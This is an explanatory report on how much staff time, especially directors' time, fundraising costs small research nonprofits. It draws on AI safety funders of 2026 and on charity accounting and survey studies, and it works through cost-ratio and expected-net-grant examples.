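# The cost of fundraising in staff time at small research organizations

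## What fundraising involves and who does it in a small research organization

Fundraising means finding people and institutions that might give money, persuading them to give, and keeping them willing to give again. A research nonprofit usually has little to sell, so gifts and grants pay for almost everything it does. Raising that income costs money, which accountants summarize in the fundraising cost ratio (fundraising expenses divided by the money raised). It also takes hours that the director and researchers would otherwise spend on research, and hardly any accounts include those hours.

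AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a useful case because a few donors supply most of its money and publish a good deal about how they decide what to fund.

### One grant from first contact to renewal

If a ten-person group wants $500,000 toward next year's budget, its director starts by looking for someone who funds its kind of work. With the largest funders, this seldom involves filling in a form. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally hold open calls for proposals. To get their attention, a group has to publish, attend conferences and ask acquaintances for introductions, which few directors would record as fundraising.

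The grantmaker then has a first conversation with the group to learn what it has done and what it would do with more money. If that goes well, the director writes an application, and funders' requirements vary a great deal. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation that gives in many fields, asks for a narrative on the context, activities, leadership, evaluation and future sustainability of the work, along with an annual budget, a project budget, audited accounts and the latest unaudited ones. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, has a shorter first form that should take under an hour, for grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, estimates that its shortest form takes about 15 minutes, according to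 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1. Both times are the funders' own estimates, and Astralis's assumes that the applicant already has a project in mind.

The funder then asks questions and makes a decision. If it approves the grant, there is more paperwork. Coefficient Giving, for example, usually does not pay grantees itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, it recommends most grants to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money should go. The outside organization that holds the account does its own due diligence while the grantee settles payment details with Coefficient's staff. Nearly all grants that reach this stage go through.

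Applicants can wait anywhere from days to half a year for a decision. BlueDot answers its smallest requests in five days on average. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open calls but can move much faster. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started funding in 2019, closed its 2026 main round on April 22 and announced the results more than five months later, on September 30. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two AI safety calls in May and promised decisions for the summer, but Manifund could find no announced winners on November 1.

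After a group receives a grant, it reports to the funder. Coefficient Giving, the big AI safety funder, requires little reporting. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it told grantees to expect a phone call or a short form about every six months and, in most cases, no formal report. Renewal takes more work. Coefficient Giving aims to open a renewal investigation at least three months before a grant ends, and it asks for nearly the same material as for a new proposal, including a budget for the next two years. If it declines to renew, it often gives an exit grant for one more year at the same annual level, but it does not guarantee this.

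Very little of this work grows in proportion to the amount requested. BlueDot's application form takes about 15 minutes for grants up to $20,000 and about 45 minutes for grants of $20,000 to $200,000, so the time triples while the maximum grant grows tenfold. The first call, the due diligence, the grant agreement and the check-ins take about as long for $100,000 as for $500,000. A larger request does take some extra time, because it draws harder questions and needs a more careful budget.

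Some of the work carries over from one funder to the next. Once a group has audited accounts, an annual budget and a clear description of its research, it can send them to every funder. But for each funder it must again learn what that funder cares about, talk with them, fit the plan to their form, pass their checks, report on the grant and seek renewal. If our group of ten raised its $500,000 as five grants of $100,000, it would need only one audit but would have to do nearly everything else five times.

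### Why the kind of money matters

How urgently a director must do all this depends on runway, which is how long the organization can operate on the money it already has. If the group of ten spends $150,000 a month and has $900,000 in the bank, its runway is six months. But if a funder gave $600,000 of that for one project, that money is restricted, and only $300,000 is left for everything else. General support, by contrast, is money the organization may spend as it sees fit, such as Coefficient's 2025 grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years.

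Restricted grants often cover little of the staff time spent winning them. In autumn 2026, the Foresight Institute, which supports work on emerging technologies, ran a call for grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000 and capped overhead at 10 percent. A $100,000 grant would provide about $10,000 for rent, bookkeeping and management. The organization would have to pay for the director's time on the application from that same $10,000 or from another funder's general support.

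A reserve is unrestricted money that an organization holds back to cover a future shortfall, so a group funded by project grants has trouble building one. The calendar above gives some idea of how large a reserve should be. A group that lost its main grant on the closing date of a round like SFF's in 2026, and applied that day, would have waited over five months for an answer. An exit grant would cover the gap, and one of SFF's Speculation Grants might, but a director can't count on either. Speculation Grants are faster awards made by around 40 individuals, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

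### Who does the work

In a group of five to fifteen people, the director nearly always does the fundraising, with help from the senior researchers. One full-time fundraiser would make up 7 to 20 percent of the staff. They could keep the calendar, assemble budgets and draft the routine parts of applications, but could not easily take over the conversations, because grantmakers deciding whether to back a research agenda want to question the people who set it.

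Coefficient Giving's recent practice puts more of this work on an organization's leader. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking describes encouraging grantees to come back with bigger plans, including larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. Only the person who runs the organization can have that discussion, because it is about strategy. Fundraising therefore takes hours from the people whose time is scarcest. Each hour should be valued at what it would have produced in its best other use, which for a director or lead researcher can be well above the hourly wage.

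### Who funds AI safety in late 2026

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving.

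The table shows Manifund's count of the wider field, made on November 1, 2026. Manifund is itself one of the funders. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grant sizes | How a group reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | $12,000 to $160M | Mostly finds grantees itself; some open calls |
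| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | unpublished | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | unpublished | Finds grantees itself; occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | $100,000 to $15M | Mostly finds grantees itself |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | mostly $100,000 to $2M in its autumn call | Occasional calls; no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | about $550,000 on average in 2026 | Open application |
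| Lightcone Commons | not yet active | $45M | unpublished | Open application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | unpublished | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | up to $1M in a joint 2026 call | Calls only, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11M | $100 to $200,000 | Open application |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | $10M | unpublished | Open application |
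| Manifund | $6M | $8M | up to $500,000 | Public proposal on its site |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M, as the Long-Term Future Fund | $4M | typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Open application |

Many of these numbers are uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants. Some money also appears twice because funders give through one another.

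The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient accounts for 54 percent of it. The six funders that take general applications from anyone account for about $142 million, or 8 percent. Coefficient's open calls would raise that share, but nobody has published by how much. Open rounds also attract many applicants. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round hosted by Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications at about $30,000 each. A small group can therefore spend its time applying for a small share of the money, or getting to know the few people who direct the rest.

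Grantmakers are short of time as well. Muehlhauser (2026), who works at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that good organizations can have funding gaps simply because they are waiting in Coefficient's queue for renewal. Another reason he gave, which bears directly on small groups, is that some organizations are trying to diversify their funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarcer.

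### New donors from AI companies

The wealth of AI company staff could change this picture more than anything else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of its employees take part in a program for donating stock. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Before the match, employees had pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion at $95 a share. The seven founders have separately promised 80 percent of their equity, but those pledges are not legally binding.

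Little of this money can reach grantees soon, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found nonprofits preparing for the money without counting on it. No one knows how much will go to AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers every cause. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (TNW, 2026) traces it to an assumed 10 percent annual payout on about $370 billion. If one percent of the employees' pledged stock went to AI safety, it would provide about $230 million, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation expects to give this year.

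Much of the money may go through existing organizations. Coefficient is recruiting donors who give over $250,000 a year, and Longview advises those who give at least $1 million. A grantee would then have no new funder to court, but it also wouldn't gain the support of another funder with independent judgment. Some groups will not take the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses gifts from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). Astralis takes no money from employees of the major AI companies.

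### More funders, more hours

Funders sometimes stop giving. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of the research nonprofit FAR.AI for 2025. By November 2026, one of them, the AI Safety Fund, had made no grants that year and seemed to be winding down, and Schmidt Sciences had no AI safety call open. An organization that depended on either one alone would have been in trouble.

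Counting funders can overstate how many independent donors a group has, though. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, so a group with grants from both may be getting much of its money from the same donor. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hurt them and the new Anthropic donors at the same time.

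It is also unclear how much work each extra donor must involve. Rowe (2023), in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, recalled funding a small animal welfare research group through about 50 supporters, none of them dominant, with some emails and calls to a few dozen people. At a much larger organization, he did no fundraising but still spent a good deal of time worrying about it, because one or two donors could decide whether the organization succeeded or failed. His 50 supporters, however, did not expect to be courted, whereas in an earlier job at an animal shelter he had spent a year courting one donor for a minor gift.

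Having a second or third funder makes an organization less likely to collapse when one leaves, but it also takes more of the researchers' time.

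## What fundraising costs in money and in leaders' time

The fundraising cost ratio is the amount a charity spends to raise a dollar. The group of ten, which spends $150,000 a month, needs $1.8 million a year. Suppose it raises exactly that, nearly all in grants, and records $36,000 in fundraising expenses: $25,000 for a part-time grant writer, $8,000 for travel to meet funders, and $3,000 for software and payment fees. Its ratio is $36,000 divided by $1.8 million, or 2 cents per dollar raised.

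Two cents is very low, and it understates the real cost because the group records the director's whole salary as administration, although the director does most of the fundraising. The size of the gap depends on how many hours directors spend on fundraising, and there is much less evidence on hours than on money.

### What American charities report

Hager, Pollak and Rooney, in *Variations in Overhead and Fundraising Efficiency Measures*, calculated the cost of raising a dollar for 37,819 American charities from their 1999 tax returns. They chose charities in five fields (arts, education, health, human services, and environment and animals) that took in at least $50,000 from gifts or events and reported some spending on fundraising or events. They counted event costs as fundraising expenses and gross event income as gifts. The median charity spent 16 cents to raise a dollar. The mean was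 24 cents, because a minority spent far more.

The table gives their results by size, in cents per dollar raised.

| Annual revenue | Median | Mean | A quarter spent at least | A tenth spent at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200,000 | 23 | 33 | 55 | 82 |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | 13 | 20 | 28 | 53 |
| $400,000 to $1 million | 13 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| $1 million to $4 million | 15 | 22 | 30 | 53 |
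| $4 million to $10 million | 17 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Over $10 million | 17 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| All | 16 | 24 | 34 | 63 |

Fundraising costs fall with size only up to about $200,000 of revenue, then stay flat and later rise slowly. Hager and colleagues had expected larger charities to have lower costs because they can spread fixed costs over more income and hire specialists. Health charities with more than $10 million averaged 30 cents, against 20 cents for those with $200,000 to $400,000. Two watchdog groups that rate American charities considered up to 35 cents reasonable for most of them. About a quarter of the whole sample exceeded that, and the smallest charities did so most often.

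Among charities with $400,000 to $1 million in revenue, those less than ten years old spent an average of 17 cents to raise a dollar, while those thirty or older spent 24 cents. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since a young charity has no list of past donors and no reputation. Young charities may spend less because many of them live on a few grants from people who already know the founders, and only later start the mailings and dinners that cost more. The tax returns can't confirm this because they don't break income down by how a charity raised it.

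The median varied modestly by field, from 11 cents for environmental and animal charities to 15 for the arts, 16 for human services, and 18 for both education and health. The fields did not include scientific research, so a research nonprofit has to find a benchmark elsewhere.

It would be a poor benchmark in any case. Hager and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each charity's ratio from its size, age and field. It starts at 25.7 cents, subtracts 2.4 for each step up through six size classes, adds 1.7 for each step up through five age classes, and then adjusts for field. A charity with $1.8 million in revenue is in the fourth size class. If it is five to ten years old, it is in the second age class, and if it counts as education, the formula adds 3.1 cents. The prediction is then 25.7 − 9.6 + 3.4 + 3.1 = 22.6 cents, more than ten times the group's own 2 cents. That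 gap is no cause for concern, because size, age and field together explained only 3 percent of the variation between charities. The researchers guessed that management experience, competition for donors, the appeal of the cause and the choice of fundraising methods matter more.

### What different methods cost

Of those guesses, the one about the choice of method has the best evidence. *A Better Method for Analyzing the Costs and Benefits of Fundraising* (Rooney, 1999) reports averages that James Greenfield, a writer on fundraising, compiled in 1996. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a survey in which Adrian Sargeant and two co-authors asked 150 of the largest British charities what each method had cost and brought in over one year. The survey results are in donations per dollar spent, so the table inverts them to match the other figures.

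| Method | Cost to raise a dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mail, large British charities, one year | $2.56 | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| All direct marketing, the same charities, one year | $2.27 | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Mail to people who have never given | $1.25 to $1.50 | Rooney |
| Mail asking past donors to renew | $0.20 to $0.25 | Rooney |
| Applications to foundations | $0.20 | Rooney |
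| Capital campaigns | $0.10 to $0.20 | Rooney |
| Major gifts, at best | $0.10 | Stanford Social Innovation Review |

All of these figures are old, and Greenfield's are rules of thumb. Still, the most expensive method costs about 25 times as much per dollar raised as the cheapest, a far bigger difference than between fields or sizes. The table doesn't include events, but a dinner that takes in $100,000 and costs $50,000 to put on costs 50 cents per dollar raised, not counting the weeks staff spent organizing it.

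The first-year figures make mail look worse than it is. Charities accept a loss on a new donor in the first year because they hope the donor will give for many years. Mal Warwick, who ran a direct marketing consultancy, told the magazine that some nonprofits pay as much as $300 to find one donor, and that most of the major donors he sees began with a gift of $25 to $100. The cheap methods at the bottom of the table therefore depend partly on earlier spending on the expensive ones. According to a practitioner's article in The Philanthropist, the groundwork for major gifts takes three years or more. A charity that starts courting donors this year records the cost now and the income much later, so its ratio will look worse than it should at first and better than it should later.

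A small research group sends little fundraising mail and gets most of its money from foundations and a few wealthy people. The closest benchmark is Greenfield's figure of 20 cents per dollar raised from foundations, but that is an average, and the cost depends heavily on the size of the grant. Because larger requests take little extra work, a $1 million grant can cost close to a tenth as much per dollar as a $100,000 grant.

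### Costs that go missing from the accounts

Hager, Rooney and Pollak, in *How fundraising is carried out in US nonprofit organisations*, cite research on 1998 tax returns in which 59 percent of the nonprofits that received direct public contributions reported no fundraising expenses. Nearly a quarter of those with more than $5 million in contributions also reported none. The study of 37,819 charities left out those that reported neither fundraising nor event costs, so its median of 16 cents describes only charities that reported at least one of these costs.

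A charity's report of zero fundraising costs can be accurate. Some charities rely on volunteers to raise all their money, and others get theirs from a parent organization or a joint campaign such as the United Way. Hager and colleagues looked up the tax returns of a few organizations that received over $1 million and had no fundraising staff. One had received a single very large government grant and did not expect to need a fundraiser again. Another had $25 million in government grants but reported no fundraising expenses, because it did not count the time and resources it had spent on getting the grants and recorded the pay of the people who wrote the applications as some other expense.

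American nonprofits have some freedom in deciding whether an expense counts as programs, administration or fundraising. If a director spends Monday on a grant application and Tuesday on hiring, the simplest choice is to record the whole salary as administration. Small charities that did this would show their leaders' fundraising hours in their overhead but not in their fundraising costs. The study of 1999 tax returns is consistent with this. The mean overhead ratio, which is administration plus fundraising costs divided by all revenue, fell steadily with size, from 39 percent in the smallest charities to 15 percent in the largest, while the fundraising cost ratio barely changed above $200,000. This does not prove that leaders' fundraising hours are recorded as administration, because small charities also pay relatively more for bookkeeping and computers, which would produce the same pattern.

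Under the accounting guidelines that Rooney examined, universities were supposed to exclude the pay of presidents, chancellors and deans from the cost of fundraising. Rooney objected that these leaders often bring in the largest gifts, and that they could do something else with their time if the university did not need the money. He proposed counting a share of their pay as a fundraising cost, and thought the share would be easy enough to estimate from their detailed calendars. But he left it out of his own study of a large Midwestern public university because collecting the data from every dean's office would have been too much work.

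His results for that university show how much the ratio depends on the definition. In 1994–95 the university spent 35 cents to raise a dollar of private gifts. Adding the fundraising office's costs for administration and for managing donated assets raised this to 42 cents. Without those added costs, counting new pledges and the present value of promised bequests as income lowered the figure from 35 cents to 27. Counting private research grants as well lowered it to 9 cents.

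That last drop matters most for research organizations. The university's private grants were nearly three times as large as its private gifts, and faculty won most of them by writing proposals. Counting the grants as money raised, but not counting the hours faculty spent on them, makes fundraising look almost four times as efficient as it does for gifts alone. A research nonprofit funded by grants makes the same mistake with nearly all of its income if it reports only its grant writer's pay.

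Nonprofits also have a reason to keep the reported figure low. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* reviews evidence that donors avoid charities with high overhead. In workplace giving campaigns, people were less likely to give to a charity, and gave less, when its overhead ratio had gone up. Rooney thought the first fundraisers to publish realistic costs might lose their jobs, because the public had long heard that raising a dollar costs only a few cents. Large foundations that know a field well may not care much about the ratio, but a group that also wants small donors has to think about how the ratio will look to them.

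### The cost of the next dollar

A director deciding whether to approach another funder needs to know the marginal cost of fundraising, meaning what it costs to raise one more dollar. Even a ratio that includes every cost is only an average over all the money raised. ArtsJournal (2014) gives the example of arts organizations that raised an average of $8 for each dollar they spent on fundraising. That average did not show that they should hire more fundraisers, because they had presumably approached their most promising donors already, and nobody knew whether one more fundraiser would raise even enough to cover a salary.

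The same thing happens to the group of ten. Suppose it has five funders, that it went to the most generous first, and that winning and keeping each one takes $15,000 of staff time a year.

| Funder | Gives | Total raised | Total staff cost | Average cost per dollar | Marginal cost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Second | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
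| Third | $200,000 | $1,700,000 | $45,000 | 2.6 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fourth | $80,000 | $1,780,000 | $60,000 | 3.4 cents | 18.8 cents |
| Fifth | $20,000 | $1,800,000 | $75,000 | 4.2 cents | 75 cents |

By the fifth funder, the group is spending 75 cents to raise each new dollar, while its average is still a respectable 4.2 cents. If it added a sixth funder who gave $10,000, it would lose $5,000, but the average would rise only to 5 cents, so nobody reading its accounts would notice the loss.

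In *Should donors care about fundraising?*, Steinberg (1986) applied this reasoning to people deciding where to give. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a charity with a ratio of 30 cents. If the charity has already set its fundraising budget and the gift does not change it, the whole $1,000 goes to the charity's work, rather than $700 of it. If the gift leads the charity to spend more on fundraising, its effect depends on how much that extra spending brings in. The ratio is an average over last year's donors, so a new donor cannot use it to predict what the gift will do in either case.

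The argument implies that a charity should keep spending on fundraising until the last dollar spent brings in just one dollar, a rule Rooney takes from a later article by Steinberg. Until that point, more fundraising leaves the charity with more money for its work, so stopping earlier to protect its ratio means giving up money. In an example Rooney borrows from another scholar, Warren Heeman, one program spends $160,000 to raise $2 million and another spends $300,000 to raise $3 million. The first has the better ratio, at 8 cents per dollar raised against 10. The second spends 14 cents per dollar to raise its extra million, which leaves it with $860,000 more for its mission.

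Rooney accepted the logic but doubted that marginal cost could replace the average. Universities find marginal costs hard to identify and harder to compare with one another, and boards will keep asking for a ratio. His practical objection matters less for a small research group, which may have only five or ten funders. Its director can list them, estimate the hours each one took last year and compare those hours with the grant it gave. But the director can't know in advance whether a new funder will say yes.

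The stopping rule also depends on the group pricing its hours correctly. The table uses what the group pays for staff time. If those hours are worth twice that, the fifth funder costs $30,000 and brings in $20,000. The group should then drop that funder unless the relationship provides something besides money, such as protection against losing the first funder.

### How much time leaders say they spend

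Surprisingly few large surveys of directors provide usable data on how much time they spend on fundraising.

In autumn 2001, Hager and colleagues sent a questionnaire to American charities with at least $100,000 in gross receipts and asked what percentage of the executive director's time went to fundraising. The answer was none in 44 percent of the organizations, more than none but under half in 53 percent, and over half in 3 percent. The middle group is too wide to be helpful, since it includes both directors who spend an hour a week on fundraising and directors who spend two days.

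The 44 percent also looks too high for any organization that depends on grants. More than a quarter of the charities in the survey received under $50,000 in grants and contributions, and some received nothing, so their directors may well have had no fundraising to do. Other directors probably did some without calling it that. On the same questionnaire, charities rated how involved various people were in fundraising, on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with professional fundraisers rated the executive director as more involved than the fundraisers.

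The survey gives no evidence that hiring a professional fundraiser frees the director from raising money. Directors, board members, volunteers and other staff were on average more involved in fundraising at organizations that had a professional fundraiser than at those that did not. A fundraiser may create work for the director by arranging more meetings with donors. Equally, organizations that depend heavily on gifts may both hire fundraisers and send their directors out to raise money. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

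Response rates were decent for such a survey. The team received 1,540 usable replies, which was 50 percent of the 3,082 organizations that got the questionnaire but only 41 percent of the 3,782 it had first tried to telephone. The results could be too low if directors who were busy raising money threw the questionnaire away, or too high if charities that cared about fundraising were keener to answer.

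Research libraries provide more precise numbers, though from far fewer people. In *Library Development*, a survey by the Association of Research Libraries, 78 libraries said whether their institution requires the director to spend a particular amount of time on fundraising. Of the 55 that said no, 38 estimated the share of time their director spent on it anyway. The median was 22.5 percent and the mean 26.5 percent, with answers from 5 to 85 percent. Another three gave hours per year, ranging from 200 to 500 with a median of 250.

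Where the institution did set an amount of time, 19 libraries reported it as a percentage, with a median of 25 and a mean of 41. The mean is unreliable because three libraries answered 100 percent and two answered 90, which would leave too little time to run a research library. These five probably misread the question. Without them, the mean falls to 21 percent, close to the figures from the other libraries.

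The libraries therefore reported that fundraising takes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the director's time, but these are estimates from memory. The three respondents who answered in hours gave a median of 250, which is 12 percent of a full-time year of about 2,080 hours and roughly half the share the others reported. Three answers are too few to prove anything, but people may think harder when they have to name a number of hours than when they choose a round percentage. ARL also had no figure from 18 of the 78 libraries, and research library directors have a university's support, which the head of a ten-person nonprofit does not.

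CompassPoint, a consultancy for American nonprofits, has surveyed far more people. *UnderDeveloped*, which it published with the Haas, Jr. Fund in 2013, draws on 11 focus groups and a survey of more than 2,700 executive directors and development directors (the senior staff in charge of fundraising). The findings are mostly about why the development director's job goes wrong. People leave it quickly, and many organizations hire someone without building the systems and culture that person would need to succeed. Much of CompassPoint's questionnaire for executives, *Research to Explore the Development Director Role in Nonprofits*, asks for opinions that cannot be converted into hours, such as how competent the development director is and how well the two of them work together.

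*UnderDeveloped* also excluded anyone whose organization had no senior fundraising post. In the 2001 survey, 63 percent of charities had no full-time fundraiser, and neither did 55 percent of those receiving $250,000 to $1 million. *UnderDeveloped* therefore leaves out most organizations whose director does the fundraising alone, which are the ones that resemble a small research group.

CompassPoint's questionnaire defined fund development to include any activity that makes donors more aware of the organization or more connected to it. A director using that definition would count a conference talk or a published report, while one who thinks of fundraising as writing proposals would count neither, so two directors with identical weeks could give very different answers.

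An earlier study from the same consultancy shows that executives can report their time in hours when asked. For *Daring to Lead 2011*, Cornelius, Moyers and Bell (2011) asked more than 3,000 executives how many hours a month they spent on their boards. The most common answer was five to ten hours, which the researchers put at 6 percent of executives' time. On fundraising, they asked what board members did rather than how many hours executives spent. Only 48 percent of executives had a board member who helped identify donors, 41 percent had one who helped cultivate them, and 42 percent had one who asked for donations. In the other organizations, staff had to do that work without the board's help.

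More recent surveys suggest that fundraising now takes more time, but don't establish how much. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Really Tough Job* (2024) surveyed more than 350 nonprofit chief executives, and over 60 percent said the time they spend raising money had increased significantly. That could mean an increase from two hours a week to four, or from fifteen to twenty-five. Four out of five said it was getting harder to raise what they needed, and nearly 40 percent named fundraising as a significant source of dissatisfaction with the job. Fewer than a quarter described their board members as enthusiastic fundraisers.

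One executive in the article, Nancy Winemiller-Basinger of Big Brothers Big Sisters of Utah, spent most of an evening with her board working out how to close a $340,000 gap in a $4.6 million budget. A survey of fundraising hours would probably leave out that evening, because she could equally have reported it as a board meeting.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 408 nonprofit leaders in August and September 2025, with a response rate of 46 percent. Their organizations all receive money from foundations that give at least $5 million a year, so the respondents know institutional funders well. Many saw a threat to their organization's existence. In a later report from the center, 66 percent of chief executives were worried about their organization's financial stability, and 39 percent reported a deficit for fiscal 2025, up from 22 percent in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Leaders in that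 position have good reason to spend more time on fundraising, but these figures don't measure how many hours they spend on it.

Another way to estimate the time is to count the hours each grant takes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, has cut the time its grantees spend on applications and reports from 75 hours to 30 over eight years. Five grants at 75 hours each would take 375 hours, or 18 percent of one full-time year. At 30 hours each they would take 150 hours, or 7 percent. Both totals leave out introductions, first conversations and failed applications, so the library directors' figure of a fifth to a quarter is plausible for someone who raises most of an organization's money, although it comes from libraries rather than research organizations. A director could get a better number by going through three months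 of calendar entries and marking the meetings that would not have happened if the group had already had all the money it needed.

### The ratio with the director's time added

As a starting point, suppose the director of the group of ten spends 22.5 percent of their time on fundraising, the median for the library directors. If the director costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, that time costs $45,000. Two senior researchers, who cost $150,000 each, spend a tenth of their time helping with applications and talking to funders, which adds $30,000. The total is the $75,000 of staff time that the group spent on its five funders.

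| What the group counts | Cost | Cost to raise a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Reported expenses only | $36,000 | 2.0 cents |
| With the director's time | $81,000 | 4.5 cents |
| With the director's and researchers' time | $111,000 | 6.2 cents |
| The same, valuing their hours at three times their pay | $261,000 | 14.5 cents |

Counting the director's time more than doubles the ratio, and adding the researchers' time triples it. The cost is still reasonable, since even 14.5 cents is below the median for charities of this size in the 1999 returns. That comparison makes the group look slightly better than it should, because the other charities may also have left out their directors' time.

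The result depends heavily on how much time the director spends on fundraising. The second line of the table would be 3.1 cents if the director spent 10 percent of the year on it, and 7.6 cents at 50 percent. The multiple of three in the last line is only an assumption, and an accountant could not supply the figure, but it changes the result more than anything else in the table.

The correction matters more for smaller organizations. A group of three that raises $500,000 and reports $10,000 of fundraising expenses also has a ratio of 2 cents. If its director costs $120,000 and devotes the same 22.5 percent of the year to fundraising, the true cost is $37,000, or 7.4 cents per dollar raised. At a charity that raises $20 million, a director who costs $300,000 and devotes the same share of time would add only about a third of a cent. If that charity also reports 2 cents, the two look equally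 efficient on published ratios, but the group of three spends more than three times as much to raise each dollar, mostly on its director's time.

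## What a grant is worth after the cost of winning it

A director deciding whether to apply for a grant has to allow for rejection, because failed applications take staff time too. A grant's value to the organization is the net grant, which is the money it brings minus the cost of applying for it, managing it and reporting on it. *Drowning in Paperwork, Distracted from Purpose* (Bearman, 2008) uses this idea to explain why some nonprofits ignore small grants. One focus group participant discouraged staff from pursuing grants under $25,000, and many others set the minimum at $5,000.

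### The expected net grant

Before the funder decides, a director can only estimate what an application would bring on average:

expected net grant = s × G − w × (a + s × r)

Here s is the success rate, G is the size of the grant, w is the value of an hour of staff time, a is the hours it takes to apply, and r is the hours it takes to manage the grant and report on it. The formula counts the application hours in full because the group spends them whether it wins or loses. It multiplies r by s because only winners have to manage a grant and report on it.

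The table applies this to two invented grants, with an hour worth $100 and a success rate of 25 percent.

| | $20,000 grant | $400,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to apply | 30 | 100 |
| Hours to report, if the group wins | 10 | 60 |
| Expected income | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected hours | 32.5 | 115 |
| Cost of those hours | $3,250 | $11,500 |
| Expected net grant | $1,750 | $88,500 |
| Share of expected income kept | 35% | 88.5% |

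At a success rate of 25 percent, a group writes four applications for each grant it wins, so winning a small grant of $20,000 takes 130 hours of staff time, worth $13,000. The grant looks much better to someone who has just won it, because they count only the 40 hours, worth $4,000, spent on that grant. If the funder caps overhead at 10 percent, as the Foresight Institute did in autumn 2026, the grant contributes at most $2,000 toward the $13,000.

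Applying breaks even when the expected net grant is zero, which happens at a success rate of w × a ÷ (G − w × r). That rate is about 16 percent for the $20,000 grant and 2.5 percent for the $400,000 grant. A director who is unsure of the odds therefore has much more room for error with the large grant than with the small one.

The result also depends on what an hour is worth, and $100 may be too low for a director. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams that had taken a lot of an applicant's time and then declined to make a grant could recommend paying up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour. At $250 an hour, each application for the $20,000 grant loses $3,125 on average, while an application for the $400,000 grant still keeps 71 percent of its expected income.

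The formula treats every dollar as equally useful, so it overrates a restricted grant for a project the group hardly wants to do. It also treats a one-in-four chance of $400,000 as equal to a certain $100,000, though the two aren't equal for a group with three months of runway. And it leaves out the protection a new funder gives against losing an old one.

### How long academics take to write a proposal

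Most of the evidence on application hours comes from academic science. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their latest proposal to NASA, the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, three American research funders. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on it, and their co-investigators together spent another 55. The count included background reading, data analysis, budgets and letters of support. Faculty at American research universities have about 11 to 15 hours a week for research during term, so one proposal takes at least eight weeks of a lead investigator's research time. At a success rate of 20 percent, applicants spend 855 hours on proposals for each one funded, or about 0.4 of a full-time year.

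The hours people spent had no relation to whether they won. This gives a director little reason to spend a third week polishing a proposal, though it doesn't prove that effort is useless. Researchers with weaker ideas may work longer to make up for them, which would hide any benefit. People who submitted more proposals did win more grants, although winning may have encouraged them to submit more.

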